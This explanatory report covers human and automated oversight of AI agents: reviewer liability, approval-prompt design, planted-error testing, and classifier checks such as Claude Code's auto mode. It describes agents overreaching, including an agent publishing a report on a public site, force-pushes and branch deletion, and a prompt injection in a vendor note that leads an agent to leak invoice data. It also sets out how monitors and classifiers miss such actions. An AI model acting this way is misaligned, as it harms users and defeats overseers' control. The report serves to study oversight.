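The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product, including software, claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a software company could not use it to claim for branches that an agent deleted.

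### Professionals who signed unchecked work

Courts have held lawyers responsible for filing false citations written by AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it and used other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read the result before filing it. The court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It refused to award legal costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

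*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, shows what can happen when several people share the checking. A partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. A colleague signed the motions and did not check the additions, and the head of their practice group let his name appear on them without reviewing them properly. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and acted reasonably.

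These lawyers do not fit Elish's description of people with little control. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, has the authority to delete it, and has a professional duty to the court. However, both cases involved chatbots, and an agent's work can be much harder to check.

Some companies have responded to the same risk by requiring more senior staff to sign off. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed parts of the report. A rule like this can give the decision to someone who knows more and has more power to refuse.

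A senior engineer's sign-off helps only if the engineer checks the work. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters. If the senior reviewer assumes that the junior one has already looked, the second signature adds almost nothing, as happened at Butler Snow. A senior engineer with 40 changes to approve before lunch could end up taking the blame for errors without preventing them.

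### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the knowledge to recognise the error, enough time to look for it and the authority to refuse. The lawyers had all three. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" but cannot see what the file does lacks the knowledge. An employee who must clear hundreds of cases a day lacks the time, and one whose manager overrules every refusal lacks the authority.

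Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person in the same position would have made the same mistake. When most people fail at a task, as Anthropic's testers did, punishing one of them is unlikely to fix it, and the company that designed the task is more responsible. But if most lawyers stopped checking citations, they would still be at fault, because checking is easy and they know they have to do it. The test is mainly useful for distinguishing errors that people cannot reliably catch from those they do not bother to catch.

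Vasquez falls between these cases. She had the authority to brake and knew that she was supposed to watch the road, but people are bad at staying alert for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself. It was fair to hold her responsible for looking at a phone, but her guilt did not reduce Uber's responsibility for a setup in which a single glance away could be fatal.

Employers can settle much of this before an accident. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or reject its output, and treat this work as part of the job, with time and training for it. If an employer cannot provide those conditions, it should take responsibility for the agent's errors rather than ask an employee to accept it.

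## Can human review be designed to work better?

Better design can help reviewers catch more of an agent's dangerous actions, but it has not yet made reviewers reliable. The most promising approach is to show them what an action will do, using information that the agent did not write. Making reviewers stop and think has had mixed results. Planting errors is a way to measure how well a reviewer works. Breaks, rotation and independent reviewers are still mostly proposals.

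### Show the effect of an action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, an ordinary permission prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

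Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a short statement of its effect, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers can open the recorded steps behind the statement, but have to decide for themselves whether the action breaks the restriction.

In a test of the design, 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four prompts. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

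| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

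Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the effect may have further reduced forbidden approvals, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). Only 20 people used each prompt, and forbidden requests were far more common than they would be in ordinary work.

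Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. The prompt was no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one short statement cannot explain a long chain. It also took twice as long to answer as the ordinary prompt, so someone who answered 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The design is therefore more practical if the agent asks less often.

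### Use information from outside the agent

A statement of effects helps a reviewer only if it is true. Passi and Singh warn builders not to leave the agent to explain its own run. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate monitor records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files the agent used to make others, without ever reading the agent's account of its work. The monitor assumes that a new file may contain something from every file used to make it, and it reports gaps in the record instead of treating them as safe.

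The volunteers saw only correct statements, but a real monitor makes mistakes. In a separate test, this monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Reviewers would get no warning about the violations it missed, and a clear display might still make them more confident, as happened when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned an agent's trace.

Another way to get independent information is to try the command. *Shall We Approve?* proposes a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it, then reports the observed effects. This would show whether "make clean && make" is harmless in a particular project. But a language model makes the decision in that system, so its results don't show how well people would use the report. Trial runs are also harder to arrange for emails and payments, which nobody can easily take back.

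Other AI models can provide a second opinion. In a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

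The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because the physicians in the heart-sound trial had also heard a general accuracy figure, and it did not help them notice the AI's decline. Reviewers can use a warning about a particular case to decide where to look. But the traffic light could mislead them if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

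Reviewers also do better when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research (five studies, 731 participants) in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task. A simpler method can therefore be worth choosing if a person can inspect it. In the fruit-fly laboratory, an agent could use a trained classifier to decide when a leg was moving, or count any speed above 20 as movement. The classifier could take more into account, but the researcher can check the simple rule by looking at a line on a graph.

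### Ask about fewer, more important decisions

Asking reviewers less often would leave them more time for each decision. One option is to have users approve the agent's plan, which they reject 39% of the time, and then let the agent work.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong setting in a later command. For example, a user might approve a plan to delete branches older than six months, and the agent might then write a pattern that matches newer ones. Plan approval therefore works best when the agent also stops for approval before any irreversible step. If the agent asks only after such a step, the paper adds, the user is notified of it but has no control over it.

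Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, though they did not test it. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. In the invoice case, the reviewer could see both how the agent made report.csv and where it would send the file, but the batch would have to end before the agent sent anything. Batch review suits edits to a document or a code base better than a series of payments.

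Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also did not reliably save time once rule-writing was included.

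The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decisions. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved two-thirds of the assistant's requests to overreach, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to notice them. A firm rule is useful when the user already knows the answer, but most of Yan's participants preferred to decide each time.

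### Make people think before they approve

Designers can also add friction to the review process so that people consider an AI's suggestion before accepting it, rather than approving it out of habit. They might delay the suggestion, require reviewers to record their own answer before seeing it, or ask reviewers what would change their minds.

An early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that friction helped people when the AI's advice was wrong. Participants chose ingredients to replace in meals to reduce carbohydrates. When they saw wrong advice with an ordinary explanation, they found the right ingredient to replace 8% of the time, compared with 27% with friction and 49% with no AI. Friction therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and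 without friction.

Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians who recorded their own answer first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's advice first. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of friction failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of psychiatric violence. Friction can make people form their own view, but it doesn't ensure that they trust that view when the AI disagrees. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that recording an answer first could still help physicians keep their skills, though it would slow diagnosis.

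*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the work of overseeing an agent. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but they did not do significantly better than those who did neither.

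Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, and it gives nearly the opposite ranking. It also suggests that faulty work was easier to judge than sound work, which contradicts the unadjusted results. They may have coded accuracy backwards, in which case the adjusted analysis would favour the questions about assumptions. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence for or against friction.

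Users' opinions are a poor guide to which kind to choose. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the two exercises most helpful when combined, although the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think*, the people who liked or trusted the system most did worst when its advice was wrong. Those who enjoy demanding thinking seemed to benefit most from friction, but they liked it less than the ordinary design. A company that chooses its approval screen by user ratings could easily reject the one that helps reviewers catch more errors.

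### Plant errors to measure the catch rate

An employer can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting some in the work. Airports have long done this in baggage screening, where software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used a similar method. Anyone who plants errors in an agent's work has to make sure, as Anthropic did, that approving them does no harm.

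One dangerous prompt per person was enough to estimate an average, but it provides little evidence about an individual. Suppose an employer wants to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 50%. If the planted errors are equally difficult and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, the binomial distribution gives the following results.

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that the 50% reviewer passes | Chance that the 80% reviewer fails |
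|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |

About 20 planted errors are therefore enough for a reasonably dependable answer. If a reviewer sees 50 actions a day and one in 100 is planted, the test takes 40 working days. Waiting for 20 real dangers at a rate of one in 1,000 would take 400 working days, and the employer would still have to find the ones the reviewer missed.

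Planted errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because rare things are easy to miss. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one image in 100 did. Planting errors makes the search less monotonous and gives reviewers feedback they would seldom get from real work.

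For the same reason, a test with many planted errors can overestimate how well reviewers do without them. The result also depends on whether the planted errors resemble real ones. A reviewer may learn to recognise a crude fake, such as a command to delete an entire disk, and still miss a wrong figure in a report. Catching a planted error also doesn't show that the reviewer understands the rest of the work, which comprehension audits are meant to test.

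### When measurement becomes surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues suggest other ways to monitor reviewers. An employer could track whether reviewers spend less time on each decision, refuse fewer requests late in a session, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can be ambiguous, since a reviewer may speed up because she is tired or because she has learned what to look for. A planted error would help distinguish the two.

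Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for meeting it. Reviewers can leave a prompt open while they do something else if managers count the seconds spent on it, or refuse harmless requests if managers count refusals.

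An employer can judge whether the review process works without scoring individuals. Ten reviewers who each see one planted error every two days would together see 20 in four working days, enough to give a rough catch rate for the team. If an individual misses a planted error, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or more training.

### Breaks, rotation and independent reviewers

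Mitchell and colleagues also recommend requiring breaks, moving people between tasks, and splitting long oversight jobs across shifts. Old experiments on vigilance make these measures plausible, but their effect on people who review agents is unknown. Breaks alone would probably help only a little, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Regular practice without AI might preserve the skills that reviewers need. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents reduced programmers' understanding of the code, and that people who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood less than those who reviewed each file. The people who accepted everything may have understood less because they were less interested in learning. The study also did not test whether practice without AI helps. The evidence that experts lose skills is mixed, so it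 is unclear how much practice would be worth the time.

Another proposal is to choose a reviewer who gains nothing when the agent's work is approved, which often rules out the person who set the task. An independent reviewer has less reason to overlook a problem, but may know less about what the user wanted. To address this, the user could check the goal and the plan while somebody else approves the irreversible steps. This is practical for a company's live systems but not for a person using an agent alone. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that reward volume, since even an independent reviewer has reason to hurry when there is too much to approve.

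### What products and official guidance recommend

Agent companies are moving away from asking users to approve every action. OpenAI designed its browsing agent Operator to request confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that the user can change the details. The second option is useful when a proposed action is mostly right, since a user who can only approve or refuse may let a small error through.

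Anthropic now lets software make most of these decisions, and in late October it began extending that approach from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps. In one case at the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and prompted the user to choose what to do next, so the user had one unusual decision to make and a clear reason for the interruption.

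Official guidance takes a similar approach. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything that crosses a boundary set by the user. In May 2026, researchers, companies and officials from several countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. For agents, they recommended matching human involvement to an action's risk and reversibility, and combining approval with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. They would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

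This guidance is sensible, but it is based more on expert judgement and companies' experience than on tests of which arrangement catches the most errors. An approval button alone is not evidence that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that evaluations of oversight should measure how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether they can recover from the damage.

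A company also needs good review to judge whether an agent has proved reliable enough to need less approval. If its reviewers caught every dangerous action, the company would have to check about 3,000 actions and find no dangerous ones to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. That number would rise to about 6,000 if reviewers caught only half of the dangerous actions, and to about 22,000 if they did no better than Anthropic's testers.

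## Can software do the checking instead?

Software can take over much of the routine checking of an agent's work. It stops more dangerous commands than most people do when asked to approve each one, but it is much less reliable at judging whether finished code is correct. It also has difficulty determining what a user has agreed to, so people still have to decide that.

### What different checks can establish

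Tests are the most common automated check on code, but a test shows only that a program works for the input it tries. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looked at 14,446 code changes by 39 agents, all of them changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, and found that 18.6% failed a stronger set. Tests that an agent writes for itself are even weaker. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), an Amazon study of ten coding agents, found that these tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake.

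A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can change only certain files and has little or no access to the network. Permission rules can also block particular commands or folders. These limits are predictable, but they allow any action that stays within them, good or bad, so an agent can ruin a project without leaving its sandbox. Anthropic says sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

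Fixed rules also cannot express much of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce at most 16.6% of the security rules that developers write in their instructions to the agent. For example, a permission rule can block a folder, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because that requires inspecting content.

A second AI model can apply that kind of instruction because it can read the contents of an action or code change. It can approve actions before they run or review the code afterwards. But its answer is a judgement, so it may be wrong, and nobody can fully predict when.

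A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. Engineers write a formal specification of what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for every possible input. The specification can still be wrong. If it requires only that the output be a list of names in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Proof is also little help with a request like "clean up old branches", because nobody has defined success precisely.

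### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules first, then a second model. The rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, along with edits inside the project and anything the user has specifically permitted. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked.

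Every other action goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run. If the classifier flags an action, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and either clears it or blocks it. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach.

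The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken one could not sway the decision. Without the tool results, however, the classifier cannot determine, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or invented it.

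### The trade-off between false alarms and misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks allowed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower judgement removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about nine of the dangerous actions and block about 850 harmless ones. With the slower judgement, auto mode would stop about eight dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. Letting one more dangerous action through to avoid about 800 false alarms is probably worthwhile in everyday programming, where constant interruptions would lead people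 to turn the check off, but not if that action could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

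Ambiguous requests can make the miss rate much higher. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the scope or risk was not. Auto mode let 81% of the unsafe actions through. Even among the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones, and it blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's, but a company whose staff give vague instructions should not expect a miss rate as low as 17%.

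Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were malicious by design, so the improvement may not carry over to honest misunderstandings.

OpenAI's version relies more on a sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. The reviewing model also refused 90.3% of a set of artificial overreaching actions. OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

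The number of actions a check blocks is weak evidence of whether it works. Auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode was useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Does auto mode reduce harm in real use?

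Anthropic's evidence from real use is encouraging but weaker than its experiment with paid testers. In the flagged sessions it graded, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but the sessions came only from accounts that agreed to share their data.

This comparison was not randomised, and some users switch out of auto mode for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, approves each action by hand when an agent is working on live systems. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is the better check.

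The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the share of all sessions that caused harm, which would help settle this. A better test would assign modes at random, at least for work where mistakes are easy to undo.

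### How many faults do AI code reviewers find?

AI code reviewers miss most faults in the more realistic tests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a known fault. The best reviewer found about a third of the faults. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in other ways. A team could therefore like a reviewer that rarely finds the serious problem. The two best reviewers did better on high-severity faults, finding nearly half. Those two ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

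Newer models still have trouble checking code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge pieces of code, half of which were wrong. The models were right 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. They differed mainly in strictness. The Claude and Chinese models accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected at least 41% of the correct code. The errors were hard to find, since the agent that made each one had already missed it.

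On small, self-contained programs, an AI reviewer can be much more accurate. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that an agent allowed to run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In a large project, whether a change is correct may depend on code elsewhere or on what the user wanted.

It can also be unclear whether the reviewer or the test is wrong. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes tools for agents, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to the web framework Django. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the 55 changes counted as wrong. But for 32 of those changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Only six clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus 5.5 accepted one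 of them at its medium and high effort settings.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the fault in their comments. A person who read those comments could have stopped the change, but a system that acted only on the verdict would have merged it. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to help people, not to decide what gets merged. But none of these three studies had people review the same code, so they do not show that people would catch more faults.

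Developers also have limited patience with false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI deliberately let its reviewer miss some faults so that its comments would be worth reading. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, which suggests that many were useful but doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* studied 1.02 million pull requests and found that involving AI agents in reviews often led to faster decisions but not to better reviews.

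### Do the agent and its checker share blind spots?

A second model adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. A fresh review by the same model found 56 errors, and a review by another company's model found 64. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 if their misses had been independent. The two reviews therefore tended to miss the same errors, though each caught some that the other missed.

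Two reviews by the original model together found only 64 errors, so adding a different model was more useful than repeating the same one. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the second model, so that model may simply have been a better reviewer. Song also could not verify the records of the original model's reviews.

Models can be especially likely to accept errors in their own work. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models' wrong code. The gap was larger for the GPT models, but they also accepted more of their own correct code, so they may have been favoring a familiar style as well as repeating their mistakes when checking.

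Using a different company's model helps, but it doesn't make the check independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or are highly accurate. As models improve, a second model's review may add less than their individual scores suggest. Many teams don't even use a different product for the review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that when AI reviewed pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent, 95.7% of the reviews came from Copilot itself. When AI reviewed Claude Code's pull requests, 0.5% of the reviews came from Claude Code.

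Having a model review its own work can still help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of programming problems at first and 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the reviewer, it solved 89.7%, so most of the gain came from having any review. No reviewer improved Claude's own drafts, and some reviews replaced a working program with a broken one.

### What is left for people

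People can give an agent information from outside its own work. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. Working alone, the agents completed 51% of the series. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When the agents were told only that their work had failed and given one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. A user can often give the same feedback without reading any code, by trying each feature before asking for the next. However, the feedback in the experiment came from hidden tests, which caught some failures that a user would miss.

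People also have to decide what the software should enforce. An engineer at Nuro bans the most dangerous commands outright, while a manager at the health company Garner has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, quotes the manager as saying he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with another person. A more accurate classifier could apply that preference better, but he would still have to state it first.

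The same is true of authorisation. With the old branches, a check can detect that a command will delete shared work, but only the user knows whether they meant to allow it. Auto mode's misses show that software can easily treat a short instruction as permitting more than the user intended.

When the software blocks an action or can't clearly classify it, a person may be asked to decide. This is a better use of attention than answering hundreds of routine prompts, but the person can still approve something dangerous. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that auto mode had blocked. They did not know about the blocks, and an explanation might have changed their minds. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, auto mode does not accept the user's approval. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes a careless click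 less likely to cause harm.

The checking software also has to be tested. This is easier than testing a human reviewer, because software does not get tired and a company can run it on 1,000 planted errors overnight. A test of that size would measure a 17% miss rate to within about two percentage points, compared with about ten for Anthropic's 52 cases. As with human reviewers, the planted errors have to be realistic, and people have to decide which actions the user authorised. The company should repeat the test whenever the model behind the check changes. It should also have people read a random sample of the actions the software allowed, since planted errors cover only the dangers somebody thought of.

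Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally, which need not take long. If 5 of an agent's 500 actions affect a live system, a user could review those five in ten minutes, at two minutes each. Reviewing all 500 at that pace would take nearly 17 hours. The automated check should still run on those five, because it may catch something the user misses.
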